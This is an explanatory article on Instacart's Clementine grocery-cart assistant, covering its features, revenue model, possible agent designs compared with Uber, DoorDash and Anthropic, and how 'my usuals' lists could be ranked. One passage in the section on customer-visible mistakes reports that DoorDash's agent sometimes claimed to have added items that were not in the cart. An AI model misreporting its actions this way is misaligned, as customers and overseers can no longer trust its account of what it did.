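# Clementine, Instacart's AI assistant that builds grocery carts

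## What Clementine is and how an Instacart order works

Clementine is an AI shopping assistant that Instacart, a grocery-ordering company based in San Francisco, launched in its app and on its website on 9 September 2026. A customer types a request such as "high-protein easy dinners for two", or uploads a photo of a shopping list, and gets back a set of products from a chosen store, ready to go into an online cart. Instacart takes orders for supermarkets and other retailers, which it does not own, and workers pick the goods off the shelves and deliver them. Clementine is part of what Instacart calls the Marketplace, the app and website where customers can order from many retailers. Instacart sells a separate assistant to grocers that run their own websites.

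Most customers in the United States and Canada can use Clementine, according to Instacart's launch press release, *Meet Clementine* (2026). Instacart did not specify who cannot. To open Clementine, a customer first selects a retailer, then taps or clicks the Clementine icon. On a phone, the icon is at the top right, above the search bar; on a desktop computer, it is at the top of the left-hand navigation bar. Because the customer chooses a store first, the conversation is about that store's products rather than groceries in general.

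Clementine can write a recipe or find one from an outside publisher, and it lists the ingredients as products. Customers can remove any they already have, such as rice or garlic, before adding the rest, as Engadget noted in *Instacart now has its own AI assistant called Clementine*. They can also make broad requests, such as everything for a football party of 20. Customers who don't want a recipe can photograph a handwritten list, or ask for promotions, cheaper alternatives or their usual items, which Clementine draws from past orders. They can mark dietary choices (gluten-free, vegetarian, nut-free or organic) once in a preference centre, and Clementine is supposed to apply them from then on.

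John Adams, Instacart's head of product, wrote in a June 2026 company blog post, *From idea to your cart in seconds*, that the assistant finalises nothing without an explicit action by the customer. A request such as "order my usuals" therefore produces only a proposal, which Instacart sometimes calls a "cart" and sometimes a "list". The customer still has to check out and pay.

### One order, from store to doorstep

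Clementine can find items and add them to the cart, and the rest of an Instacart order works as it did before. An Instacart guide for new customers, hosted on the website of Montgomery County, Maryland, describes the usual steps. The customer enters an address and picks a store, then searches for items or browses by department and presses a plus sign beside each one. The customer then opens the cart, reviews it, goes to checkout and chooses a time for delivery or pickup. If nobody will be home, the customer can ask for the bags to be left at the door, and the app prompts the worker to photograph them there.

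That worker, whom Instacart calls a shopper, collects the items in the store, following the order on a phone. The cart is only a request until the shopper finds the items. Even if the assistant chose well, the customer gets a replacement or a refund for anything the store has run out of.

An Instacart order involves the customer, the retailer, the shopper and, less visibly, the advertiser. Instacart's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report filed with the US securities regulator for April to June, describes how money moves between them. Customers pay for the goods plus service and delivery fees, or buy an Instacart+ membership, which removes the delivery fee on orders over a certain size. Retailers generally pay Instacart a percentage of the purchase, a fee per transaction, or both. Shoppers are independent contractors, and Instacart pays them mainly by the batch, meaning one or more orders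 handled in a single trip. Advertisers, mostly brands whose products the retailers sell, buy sponsored placements, display ads and coupons. Some pay when a customer sees or clicks on an ad, so Instacart can earn money even if the customer never adds the product to the cart.

Dividing the quarter's totals by its 90.3 million orders gives rough averages for a single order. The customer pays about $115, including taxes, tips and fees. Instacart books about $8.26 in transaction revenue, which is what remains of the fees after it pays shoppers and gives refunds and discounts. It books another $3.29 or so in "advertising and other" revenue, which comes from brands and retailers on top of the customer's $115 and makes up more than a quarter of the company's revenue. These averages mix Marketplace orders with orders on grocers' own sites, and "other" includes software that retailers subscribe to.

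Where a retailer pays a percentage, Instacart earns more when Clementine builds a larger cart. But refunds for missing items are deducted from transaction revenue, so a large cart full of items the store doesn't have is bad for business. Advertising also gives Instacart an interest in which brand goes into the cart, though the company launched Clementine without ads and began testing them there only in December, as PYMNTS reported in *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine* (2026).

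### What happens to "order my usuals"

A language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text and often images, that continues the text it is given. A model given only the words "order my usuals" could write a sensible grocery list, with milk, eggs and probably bananas, but the list would be a typical household's because the model has no record of what this customer bought last month. It also has no information about what the chosen store sells or charges.

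Developers get around this by connecting the model to other software. They give it a written description of each function it can use, called a tool, and list the details the tool needs to run. When the model needs a tool for its next step, it produces a tool call instead of an ordinary reply. This is a short structured request containing the tool's name and the required details. A conventional program carries out the request and passes the result back to the model as more text, so the model never accesses the store's database directly.

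Instacart has not published the tools behind Clementine, but it offers a pair of them to a different assistant. The directory page for Anthropic's Claude, Anthropic's *Instacart*, lists two, with the names "search_products" and "cart". An assistant handling "order my usuals" would need at least one more, for looking up past orders. With those three, the job might go like this:

1. The model calls the order-history tool and gets back the customer's purchases from recent months.
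2. It picks out the items that recur, say oat milk, a certain coffee and chicken thighs.
3. It calls the product search once for each item, at the chosen store, and gets back matching products with prices.
4. The coffee is missing from the results, so it searches again for something close.
5. It writes out the proposed list, and when the customer approves, it calls the cart tool to add the products.

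A language model that chooses each step based on the result of the last one is called an agent. The fourth step shows how an agent differs from a fixed script, since nobody had to write a rule in advance for missing coffee. The freedom to choose steps also allows mistakes to carry into later ones. If the model mistakes a one-off purchase for a habit in the second step, the later steps will find and price the wrong item.

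Clementine may not handle this request as an agent. Instacart could equally use a language model only to recognise what the customer wants, then pass the request to an ordinary reordering program that uses no model. The customer would see much the same list either way. Instacart calls the assistant it sells to grocers, which shares Clementine's technology, "agentic". But in a help page written before the September launch, Instacart said only that generative AI helps to power "parts" of the experience.

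### From Ask Instacart to Clementine

Instacart first put a language model into its app in 2023, as a search tool called Ask Instacart. In the announcement, published by MarTech Series as *Instacart Launches New AI-Powered Food Inspiration Search Tool, Ask Instacart*, the company said it had combined its own models and catalogue with OpenAI's ChatGPT API, which lets other firms' software send text to OpenAI's models and receive replies. Customers could type a question (what to serve with lamb chops, which fish is similar to salmon) into the ordinary search bar instead of a product name, and get an answer along with products to buy. Instacart restricted the tool to questions about food. It planned from the beginning to match those questions with brands' sponsored products, and was more cautious about this with Clementine three years later. As the announcement describes it, Ask Instacart gave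 recommendations and lists of ingredients, and customers filled their own carts.

On 4 November 2025 Instacart (2025) announced a suite of AI products for retailers, including Cart Assistant, which grocers could offer to their own customers. According to CNBC's *Instacart rolls out AI tools for grocers*, it combined meal planning, budgeting and product recommendations in one assistant, for use on a retailer's website or on the screens of Instacart's smart shopping carts. Sprouts Farmers Market and Kroger were to be the first to offer it. According to Modern Retail's *Instacart launches custom AI assistants for retailers, and its own* (2026), by September 2026 the grocers that Instacart named as newly live were Food Bazaar, Heritage Grocers Group and Woodman's, and Kroger had launched its own assistant the month before.

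Meanwhile, Instacart had been testing an assistant with customers of its own Marketplace since early 2026. In June it released the assistant to millions of people in the United States, still without a proper name, through a green diamond beside the search bar. Most of Clementine's features were already recognisable in this version. Customers could photograph a list, plan meals, ask for deals on their usual items, or request a barbecue for 10 people under $100. The assistant also drew on each customer's order history and on the preferences stored in Smart Shop, an earlier system that Danker had presented in *Introducing Smart Shop* as the foundation for personalising the whole app. Ask Instacart had already used a customer's shopping history to suggest questions in the search bar. The June version added the ability to read photographed lists and produce a finished cart.

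In September, Instacart named the assistant Clementine and extended it to Canada. The launch announcement lists three features that Adams's June description does not: recipes from publishers, reordering as a feature in its own right, and an expanded preference centre. Some of these may already have worked in June, but an outsider can only compare the two published lists. Seven weeks after the launch, DoorDash agreed to buy Instacart for about $17 billion, as Valerie Gritton (2026) reported in *DoorDash to acquire Instacart in $17B deal as Q3 revenue climbs 34%*.

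### The trouble with the name "Cart Assistant"

Coverage of these products from before September 2026 is confusing, in good part because Instacart used the name "Cart Assistant" for two of them. The company announced Cart Assistant as a product for grocers, but the announcement also used looser wording, repeated in Chain Drug Review's *Instacart rolls out new enterprise AI solutions to democratize AI for grocers*, that called it "Instacart's AI assistant". The company then began using the name for the Marketplace tool as well. Adams wrote "our AI assistant" throughout the text of the June post, but a footnote on order sizes refers to orders placed with "Cart Assistant". Instacart's help page from before the launch, which appears on a delivery site for the office-supply chain Staples, uses that name throughout and directs readers to the same green diamond. On 24 August, PYMNTS's *Instacart's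 AI Assistant Turns Chitchat Into Cha-Ching* (2026) still discussed bigger orders from "Instacart's Cart Assistant".

On 11 February 2026, Uber launched a Cart Assistant in its delivery app, Uber Eats, that also turns typed lists and photos into grocery baskets, as Axios reported in *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping* (2026). It shares a name and an idea with Instacart's product but is otherwise unconnected to it.

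Since September, "Clementine" has meant the assistant on the Marketplace, and "Cart Assistant" has meant the Instacart version that a grocer runs under its own brand, with its own choice of name, tone and recipes. Grocery Dive described the two as using the same technology. An older figure for "Cart Assistant" may belong to either one, and the only way to tell is to check whether the source is about Instacart's app or a grocer's site.

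### What rests on Instacart's word

Nearly everything known about how Clementine works comes from Instacart. Engadget, Grocery Dive and Modern Retail all covered the launch, but their descriptions of what the assistant can do mostly restate the press release, and Modern Retail's additions come largely from interviews with Instacart executives, so the coverage doesn't independently confirm the company's claims. Anyone with an account can check that the icon exists and that a photographed list comes back as products. But people outside the company can't verify that "millions" of customers had access in June, that the assistant improves with use, that orders placed with it are larger than average, or that it is built on 1.6 billion past orders, as Instacart says.

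Instacart's claims also vary with the setting. In the press release, it describes suggestions based on what is on the shelves in real time, but on the earlier help page it warned customers that suggested items may not be available when they shop and that prices may be estimates. The help page is probably the better guide to what customers should expect, because Instacart wrote it for people about to spend money.

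As evidence that people want such a tool, Instacart cites a survey of 2,059 American adults that it commissioned from The Harris Poll in early June 2026. About 83% said that deciding what to make for dinner causes them stress, while 8% were using AI for meal planning or grocery shopping. The survey is decent evidence that this stress is common, but not that Clementine relieves it.

Without a statement from Instacart or a supplier, there is no good basis for naming the language model behind Clementine. Instacart's launch announcement names none, and mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google only as partners whose own chatbots can pass a grocery order to Instacart. Adams wrote in June of proprietary models for search, recommendations and availability, but these may not be language models. OpenAI has said that Instacart uses its APIs alongside Instacart's own technology to give customers personalised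 recommendations, which could describe either Clementine or an ordinary search page. Ask Instacart's connection to ChatGPT dates from 2023, and a company can change the model behind a product without customers noticing. Ryan Hamburger, Instacart's chief commercial officer, told Modern Retail that Instacart shares less data with OpenAI than with the assistant embedded on its own platform. He was explaining why Instacart wanted its own assistant when people could already shop through ChatGPT, and his remark does not establish whose model that assistant runs on.

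## Turning a message or a photo into a shopping list

Instacart's launch announcement includes the sample message "I need a week of budget-friendly kid lunches". Before Clementine can fill a cart, software has to turn that request into supermarket products, such as bread, sliced turkey and apples, in roughly the right amounts. With a photographed list, the software has to read the handwriting first, then match the items to products and amounts in the same way.

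Customers can type a message or upload a photo, and they can also tap suggested prompts and quick-reply buttons, as Adams wrote in June. Instacart has disclosed very little about how Clementine turns these inputs into a shopping list. Cart Assistant, which shares Clementine's technology, uses foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), computer vision and "agentic AI", according to Instacart, but the company hasn't explained how these work together. It has disclosed much more about its search engine. Uber, DoorDash and Anthropic have published designs for whole assistants of this kind, which are the best available guide to how Clementine could work.

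### Instacart's search engine and its "microagents"

Customers type things like "bread no gluten" into Instacart's search bar, and engineers call working out what they mean "query understanding". *Building The Intent Engine*, a November 2025 Instacart engineering post by Zhu, Shu and colleagues, explains how the company rebuilt this part of its search with language models.

One task is to match the query to categories in the catalogue. The old model learned from what people bought after searching, so when a customer searched for bread and then bought bananas, it learned a false association. In the new version, the software collects the categories that customers most often buy from after a query, a language model ranks them, and a filter removes any that are too far from the query in meaning. The purchase data is still useful because a language model lacks information about how Instacart's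 customers use words. *How Instacart transformed its search and discovery using an LLM-driven approach* (Tenneti and Gudla, 2025) gives the example of "protein", for which the model suggested chicken and tofu, while customers typing that word tended to want shakes and bars.

The engine also rewrites queries so that it has alternatives to try when a search finds too little. When the engineers simply asked a model for rewrites, it could turn "1% milk" into "one percent milk", which is correct but doesn't help find a different product. Separate prompts for substitutes, broader terms and synonyms worked better, and rewrite coverage rose from half of search traffic to over 95%.

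A large model labels the brand, product and attributes in common queries in advance and stores the results. A much smaller model, trained on the large one's output, labels the rare queries as they come in, which make up only 2% of the total. It takes about 300 milliseconds, down from nearly 700 before the engineers optimised it and moved it to faster chips.

Clementine probably depends on this engine. An assistant that comes up with "kids yogurt" still has to search the store for it, and Adams listed search among the company's own models behind the assistant. But the engine was designed for searches of a few words. Zhu and colleagues left for future work the problem of distinguishing a search for "lasagna ingredients" from one for a "quick lasagna recipe", and Clementine has to make distinctions like that all the time.

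In *The 'brownie recipe problem'*, an early 2026 VentureBeat interview, Instacart's chief technology officer, Anirban Kundu, described a task similar to the assistant's: when a customer wants to make brownies, the model also needs information on what local stores have, whether the customer prefers organic eggs, and which products will survive delivery. Loading a customer's entire purchase history into a reasoning model would be unmanageable, so Instacart uses a large model only to interpret the request and sort products into categories. Smaller models then handle narrower questions, such as which foods go together, what could replace a missing item, or what counts as a healthy snack for an eight-year-old.

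Kundu also said that Instacart prefers "microagents" to one large agent. He was talking about payment systems and the outside checkout and catalogue systems that Instacart connects to, each of which fails in its own way. He didn't say that Clementine uses separate agents to interpret a customer's message.

### Uber's fixed graph

Biyani, Sahoo and Sousa (2026), in *Cart Assistant*, describe the design of Uber Eats Cart Assistant as a "state graph". Programmers decided in advance what the steps are and how they connect. Language models handle the ambiguous parts, and ordinary code does the rest:

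1. A language model reads the message or image and writes a plan. For each item, the plan contains search terms, the reason the customer needs it, information about quantity and any limits.
2. Code searches the store's inventory and attaches prices, deals and availability to the candidate products.
3. A language model grades each candidate on a fixed scale that runs from direct match to poor match.
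4. Code applies price limits and requests for sale items.
5. A model and some arithmetic convert amounts such as "12 eggs" into packages.
6. Code assembles the cart, and a model writes any text that goes with it, such as recipe instructions.

In the first step, the planner turns the request into a shopping list. A customer might ask for pasta for two, paper towels, and a vegan protein powder under $20 in one message. The planner has to break the pasta dish into ingredients and apply "vegan" and the $20 limit only to the powder. If the customer asks for eggs, bread and milk for under $30 in total, the limit applies to the whole cart.

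The planner also records the reason for each search separately from the search terms. For a gluten-free lasagne, one item has the search term "gluten-free pasta" and a note that the pasta is for lasagne and must be gluten-free. The search engine gets a short phrase it can handle, and the model that grades the results gets the note. This also lets the software prefer canned tomatoes for a stew and fresh ones for a salad.

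Because each step has a narrow task and a fixed output format, engineers can see which one went wrong, and code can reject a malformed plan before any search takes place. This makes the system more predictable than one large prompt would be, but its models are still sensitive to changes in their prompts. Biyani and colleagues warn that a prompt change that improves how the system handles recipe requests may make it worse at plain shopping lists, and that even a change in punctuation can have outsized effects.

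### Anthropic's model in a loop

*A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026), which draws on Anthropic's work with retailers, marketplaces and travel companies, recommends nearly the opposite. A single agent handles the whole conversation, with no separate program to sort the requests first. The agent searches, asks questions and displays products, repeating these steps until it has met the customer's goal.

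The model always has the instructions that most conversations need, including those for product search and the cart. Instructions for less common jobs are in "skills", which the model loads as needed. As a starting point, Shazal and Koen put anything relevant to at least a third of conversations in the permanent instructions, along with critical facts such as allergies.

If the store has no gluten-free lasagne sheets, a model in a loop can look for another gluten-free pasta, switch to a baked pasta dish and change the other ingredients to suit, or ask the customer which they would prefer. The steps that Biyani and colleagues list don't include returning to the menu after a failed search. Uber could add that step, but its engineers would have to anticipate the need for it.

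Developers can give the model more freedom and still limit what it does. In the Anthropic design, the cart accepts only product numbers that the store's server has supplied in that session, so code rejects any product the model makes up. The tools also call the retailer's existing search and inventory systems, so the model doesn't invent its own way of ranking products.

Shazal and Koen advise against dividing a shopping conversation among several agents. Each handoff can lose information, multiply how much text the models process and add seconds of delay. They report that one agent with skills beat the divided design on quality in comparisons at several companies, often at lower cost. They give no figures, and Anthropic sells the models, so it benefits from advising companies to rely on one capable model. I still take the point about handoffs seriously because DoorDash ran into the same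 problem.

### DoorDash's mixture

DoorDash started with a single agent for groceries, which interpreted the request, wrote the searches and ranked the products. According to *Build, Judge, Optimize* (Herrera, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DoorDash and a company called Metis, these jobs interfered with one another as the tools returned more text, and early ambiguities passed unnoticed into later steps. The developers replaced the agent with an orchestrator, an agent that breaks up the request and hands the pieces to specialised sub-agents. This introduced a new problem, as the orchestrator sometimes didn't pass on information that a sub-agent needed.

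The version DoorDash launched in June 2026 as Ask DoorDash combines both approaches. *Building DoorDash Assistant* (Wei, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system processes a message. The message first reaches a gateway, which handles logins and the connection to the app. An orchestrator then sends it to either a restaurant agent or a grocery agent, which share tools for searching stores, looking up past orders and changing carts. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software.

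In *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 4)*, Flores and Arango (2026) give the example of a customer who asks for a chicken pot pie delivered within half an hour, then decides to make it at home. The conversation has to move from restaurants to groceries without the customer noticing a change. The orchestrator "pins" the conversation to one agent until the subject changes, which avoids a routing decision on every message. The grocery agent loads skills much as Anthropic recommends, which cut its typical instructions from about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 10,000. Code inside the tools enforces permissions and business rules, whatever the model outputs.

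DoorDash and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to. DoorDash divides its assistant mainly by line of business, partly so that teams can test and release their agents separately, and one agent usually handles the rest of a grocery conversation once it has begun.

Some requests don't need a model. Shillington and Wei (2026) explain in *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 5)* that when a customer taps "Reorder my last cart", DoorDash uses ordinary code to return the list almost immediately. If the store no longer has an item, the request goes to the grocery agent.

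For ordinary grocery lists, a fixed graph seems safer to me because the steps hardly vary and engineers can test each one. A loop is better for a conversation that changes direction or a recipe that doesn't work if one ingredient is missing. Kundu's account of a large model followed by smaller ones sounds more like Uber's design, while Instacart's use of "agentic" suggests a loop. This isn't enough evidence to tell whether Clementine uses a fixed graph or a loop.

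### How long it takes and what it costs

Wei and colleagues give illustrative figures for one request to Ask DoorDash, for a $60 vegetarian list for two people. The request takes six to eight calls to language models and 20 to 30 seconds, and the input reaches the low hundreds of thousands of tokens, including the candidate products. Flores and Arango later reported that one model change cut the median response time by 35% and the next cut it by another 40%, or about 61% together. If both changes came after Wei and colleagues' June example and affected it equally, the wait would be about 8 to 12 seconds, but DoorDash hasn't published an updated figure. According to InfoQ's *How DoorDash Built an AI Shopping Assistant*, co-founder Andy Fang has said that a single prompt can complete a cart in under two minutes, about five times faster than by hand.

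Kundu would like responses in under a second and said that 15 seconds of reasoning at every interaction would lose the user. Shazal and Koen have found that a relevant answer and a finished task increase retention and cart size more than small gains in speed do. Both views could be right, because someone looking for milk expects an instant answer, while someone who would otherwise run 20 searches can probably tolerate a wait.

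Uber gives no response time, but its software handles the items in parallel once the plan exists, so long lists don't take proportionally longer. If each of 20 items took two seconds, handling them one at a time would take 40 seconds, while two batches of ten would take about four. The total depends mostly on the slowest items and on how many the system can process at once.

The number of steps in a loop is harder to predict. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of shopping for baskets of goods with budgets and coupons, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.8 tool calls per task with extended reasoning and 3.7 without. GLM-5.2 made fewer calls with reasoning (7.1) than without (9.4). A slower, more capable model can therefore finish sooner if it needs fewer steps, and Shazal and Koen suggest considering one when tasks often take more than about five turns. Just writing a typical response of 500 to 700 tokens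 takes five seconds or more, so they advise showing products as the model produces them.

Model providers charge by the token, and much of the input is the same from one call to the next. Anthropic stores the repeated part and charges a tenth of the normal price to read it again, though storing it costs about 25% extra the first time. The best shopping deployments that Shazal and Koen have seen reuse 90% to 99% of their input. By my arithmetic, that cuts the input bill to roughly 11% to 22% of full price. None of the companies gives a cost per cart in these accounts. That figure matters most because a cheap model that needs several attempts may cost more than an expensive one that gets it right.

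### A week of kid lunches

Instacart hasn't shown how Clementine plans the company's sample request, but a plan in Uber's format shows how much the customer left out. The message gives a meal, a time period and a wish to save money. The app also has the chosen store and any saved preferences. Clementine has to assume the rest or ask the customer.

| What the plan needs | What the message gave | Sensible assumption | Ask first? |
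|---|---|---|---|
| Number of children | "Kid", no number | Two | Yes |
| Days | "A week" | Five school days | No, but state it |
| Where they eat | Nothing | At school, with no way to heat food | No, but state it |
| Allergies and school nut rules | Nothing | None that is safe | Yes, unless already saved |
| Spending limit | "Budget-friendly", no figure | Prefer cheaper products | No, but show the total |
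| Food already at home | Nothing | None | No, the customer can remove items |

Two children need ten lunches over five days. The model might plan turkey and cheese sandwiches for three days and pasta salad for two, with a piece of fruit every day. That means six sandwiches, four portions of pasta salad and ten pieces of fruit. The sandwiches need 12 slices of bread, plus turkey and cheese. The search terms could be "sandwich bread", "sliced turkey", "sliced cheddar", "short pasta", "cucumber" and "apples", each with a note that the food is for children's packed lunches and that a low price matters.

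The assumptions have very different consequences. One child at school for five days needs five lunches, while three children at home for seven days need 21. One loaf may be enough for one child or two, but two children need twice as much fruit. Choosing the wrong type of pasta hardly matters, but wrongly assuming that a child has no nut allergy could put them in hospital.

Researchers have tried to turn this judgement into a rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has the agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve its next tool calls. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a model lists the possible answers that would make the shopping assistant act differently and estimates how likely each one is. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instructs the agent to consider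 whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or whether it is guessing at something the user forgot to mention. By any of these tests, Clementine should ask about the number of children but not the shape of the pasta.

Asking more questions doesn't always help, either. In software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or fell as the agent asked more questions, and the user had more work to do. Customers may also not know what they want until they see it. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested shopping agents on simulated customers, some of whom couldn't settle all their preferences by answering questions. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 57.0% when questions could bring out every preference and 27.7% when some preferences required other kinds of help. A parent who can't say which lunches the children will eat may find it easier to react to a draft.

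DoorDash's grocery agent mixes questions with drafts. It can show a few multiple-choice questions, and before it finishes a recipe list it asks which staples, such as flour and oil, the customer already has. It also states its assumptions so the customer can correct them. Clementine's quick-reply buttons could serve the same purpose, but Instacart hasn't said when Clementine pauses to ask questions.

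### A list on the fridge

A handwritten list is easier in one way because the customer has already decided what to buy. In Uber's design, the same model reads both text and images, and a plan made from an image goes through the same steps as one made from text. Instacart has not published figures on how often Clementine reads a handwritten line correctly.

Even a legible item on a shopping list can be ambiguous. A customer may write "milk" when the store sells dozens of kinds. If past orders show that the customer always buys the same one, the assistant can choose that. Otherwise, it can pick a common carton and offer alternatives. "The good bread" means something only within the household, and a literal search could match any loaf with "good" in its name. If the order history shows no clear favourite, the assistant should ask.

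"2 lem" is probably two lemons, although it could be two bottles of lemonade. Fish and parsley elsewhere on the list would make lemons more likely. Relying on context is riskier with the smudge, because the model can fill in a word that is common on grocery lists but that nobody wrote. I think the assistant should leave that line blank and show the customer that part of the photo. None of the companies has said whether its assistant does this.

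### Mistakes a customer can spot

A missing item is the easiest mistake to catch, because the counts differ if the paper has 14 items and the screen has 13. Duplicates are also fairly obvious, for instance when a recipe needs eggs and the customer has asked for eggs separately.

It is harder to notice when the system loses a condition from the request. The assistant may say it is planning a gluten-free lasagne but put ordinary wheat pasta on the list. This can happen when one part of the system interprets the request correctly but doesn't pass the condition on. Customers with allergies need to check the product itself rather than rely on the assistant's message.

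The assistant can also report something that didn't happen. In Ask DoorDash, the agent sometimes claimed to have added items that weren't in the cart. Wei and colleagues group such errors with wrong prices and closed stores recommended as open, in what they call the largest potential category of failure. To address this, DoorDash makes the agent check each claim against the live system, and a customer can do much the same by opening the cart.

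The recipe itself can be wrong. In 2024, 404 Media found that some recipes Instacart suggested, many of them with AI-generated pictures, used bizarre measurements and ingredients that didn't seem to exist. An experienced cook would notice these errors, but a beginner might blame the store for not stocking the ingredient.

The hardest errors to catch are reasonable guesses that the assistant never mentions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research assistants, distinguishes between an agent that asks about a vague request, one that states an assumption and carries on, and one that shows no sign of noticing the problem. The third kind can still produce a list for kids' lunches that looks complete and has every product in stock. But if it assumed two children without saying so, a parent of three may not notice until the fruit runs out on Thursday.

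## Using past orders and stated preferences

A household's past orders can settle some of these guesses. If a parent has bought 15 small yoghurts every week since September, the household more likely has three schoolchildren than two. The assistant also uses Smart Shop preferences and, as Adams wrote in June, what it learns from each interaction, including what customers accept, change or reject and what they later come back to ask for. Adams said learning this way improves the assistant both for individual households and overall. Instacart hasn't explained how it stores what the assistant learns, or how much weight it gives one conversation compared with years of orders.

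Order history takes no effort from the customer, but it shows what people bought, often without the reason. Saved preferences are explicit, though few people will fill in a long form. A conversation can supply the reason ("the kids have gone off yoghurt"), if the software saves it.

### Working out "my usuals"

Instacart hasn't published the formula that Clementine uses for "Shop my usuals", but three simple measures are enough to show the problem: purchase frequency, time since last purchase and typical interval. Purchase frequency is the share of a customer's orders that contain a product. The typical interval is the median gap between purchases of that product. The median is the middle value, so one long holiday doesn't distort it.

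Suppose a household orders once a week and is about to place its 53rd order. It has bought milk every time. It buys rice every eight weeks, most recently in week 44. It bought a birthday cake once, in week 45, and nappies every week up to week 33, when the youngest child stopped needing them.

| Product | Purchase frequency | Weeks since last purchase | Typical interval | Needed now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
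| Milk | 52 of 52 orders (100%) | 1 | 1 week | Yes |
| Nappies | 33 of 52 (63%) | 20 | 1 week | No |
| Rice | 6 of 52 (12%) | 9 | 8 weeks | Yes |
| Birthday cake | 1 of 52 (2%) | 8 | None | No |

If the assistant lists everything that appears in at least half of the orders, the customer gets milk and nappies. Lowering the cut-off to 10% adds the rice but keeps the nappies. No cut-off can produce the right list, because nappies appear in more orders than rice.

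Counting only the last ten orders removes the nappies, but rice and birthday cake each appear in one of those ten, so frequency still doesn't distinguish them.

Dividing the time since the last purchase by the typical interval between purchases works better. Milk scores 1, rice about 1.1 and nappies 20, while the cake has no score because the household bought it only once. A rule that accepts scores from 0.8 to 3 picks milk and rice. The lower limit stops the assistant from proposing more rice the week after the household bought some, and the upper limit excludes products so long overdue that the household has probably stopped buying them.

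The limits are still a compromise. In weeks 34, 35 and 36 the nappies score 1, 2 and 3, so the assistant would propose them three times after the family stopped needing them. An upper limit of 1.5 would reduce that to once, but milk would then disappear from the list whenever the household skipped a week. A customer who removes the nappies in week 34 and tells the assistant why gives it better evidence than several weeks without buying them.

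### What trained models add

Researchers usually fit such rules to data rather than choose the limits by hand. Instacart made this easier in 2017, when it released more than three million anonymised orders and ran a public competition to predict which earlier purchases would be in a customer's next order. The dataset is still a standard test. Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026) used it in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, along with another public grocery dataset and a private one.

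The researchers, who work at Walmart, calculated 28 features for each product that a customer had bought before. These covered the three measures above, the customer's general shopping behaviour and the product's popularity with other customers. They trained two conventional models on the features, a set of decision trees and a small neural network. They also gave the features as text to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training either on the task, and asked for a score for each product. The simplest method in the comparison ranked products by how often the customer had bought them.

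On the Instacart data, 34% of the five products each customer had bought most often appeared in that customer's next basket. The figure was 41% for the neural network's top five, 40% for the decision trees', 38% for GPT-4o's and 26% for Gemini's. The neural network and decision trees therefore predicted about one more product correctly for every three lists of five than ranking by purchase frequency did. On the other two datasets, the language models generally did worse than the frequency ranking.

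Even the best method got roughly three products in five wrong. That figure overstates the problem, since a customer who rebought only two products could yield at most two correct answers out of five. The test also counts a product as wrong if the customer would have welcomed it but didn't buy it that week. Still, the error rate is a good reason for Clementine to present "my usuals" as a proposal.

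The language models' poor results are weaker evidence. Cao and colleagues tested them on only 100 customers per dataset, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance, and much stronger models now exist. Still, their explanation is plausible that a model may identify what matters about one product but fail to score dozens of products on a comparable scale. Adding percentiles, which show whether a value is high or low for that customer, didn't improve GPT-4o's rankings.

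One sensible design would have a conventional program rank the products and a language model interpret the request and explain the result. The explanations also need testing. Cao and colleagues had the language models name the three features behind each score, then gave the trained rankers typical values for those features and measured how much the rankings worsened. The results varied between datasets and didn't consistently match those of methods built to explain a particular ranker. An assistant could explain a suggestion by correctly saying that a customer bought coffee in most of their recent orders, even if that fact does little to predict the next order.

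Looking at categories instead of individual products can also improve the predictions. *GrocLM* (2026), which describes a language model for recommending grocery categories, points out that a family may switch from Fuji to another apple while its demand for apples stays steady. Similarly, when a child moves up a nappy size, the old product appears abandoned and the new one has no purchase interval yet, but the category shows an unbroken weekly habit. *T-REX* (2026) uses much broader categories, mapping 29,000 products to 35 categories, an average of about 830 products in each. This makes whole baskets easier to predict, but an assistant can't tell from such a broad category which product to add. Clementine would need the category to judge when something is due and the product history to choose the brand and size.

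Instacart also combined language models with older software when it rebuilt the recommendations on its Shopping Hub pages, according to daily.dev's summary of a post by Instacart's Moein Hasani. One agent invents themes for the customer's page, and a smaller model, trained on a larger one's output, writes search keywords for each theme. A filter removes unsuitable or repetitive suggestions, and Instacart's existing ranking system orders the products. Running the filter on a small specialised model cut its cost by 99% compared with a large language model. The generated suggestions did better than fixed ones in offline evaluations, which don't show whether customers bought more of what they wanted. Shopping Hub pages are meant for browsing, and Instacart hasn't said that Clementine uses the same system.

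### Smart Shop and the preference centre

Smart Shop infers likely dietary preferences from purchases and searches, and stores the preferences customers set themselves. Inference is difficult because many people who buy chicken breast, which Danker noted is low in carbohydrates, aren't interested in a low-carb diet. Someone who also buys cauliflower rice and searches for keto bread probably is. Danker wrote that conventional machine learning needs massive datasets to tell these customers apart and that language models help by filtering out the noise, but he gave no accuracy figures.

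Smart Shop can also check its guess with a quick question, such as "Show more low-carb options?" The customer's answer replaces an inference with a stated preference. The system covers some needs besides diet, including nappies for toddlers and natural dog food.

Customers can set preferences under "Smart Shop preferences" in their account settings. Danker's version offered 14 common preferences, including vegan, pescatarian, lactose free and low sodium. Instacart expanded the preference centre for Clementine but did not list all the choices.

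The software can apply a preference only if it can identify which products satisfy it. Instacart uses AI models to read product information and photos and attach what it calls Health Tags, which people then review. When Danker wrote, 30 tags covered about half a million food and drink products, or about 3% of a catalogue of 17 million items that also includes non-food items.

A missing tag may therefore mean that a product is unsuitable or only that it hasn't been tagged yet. Instacart defines ingredient-free labels, such as gluten free, as covering products whose packaging or description makes that claim, so a naturally gluten-free food could lack the label. Labels such as keto and paleo have no official definition. Clementine could rule out much of the store if it accepted only tagged products, but accepting untagged ones could break the customer's rule.

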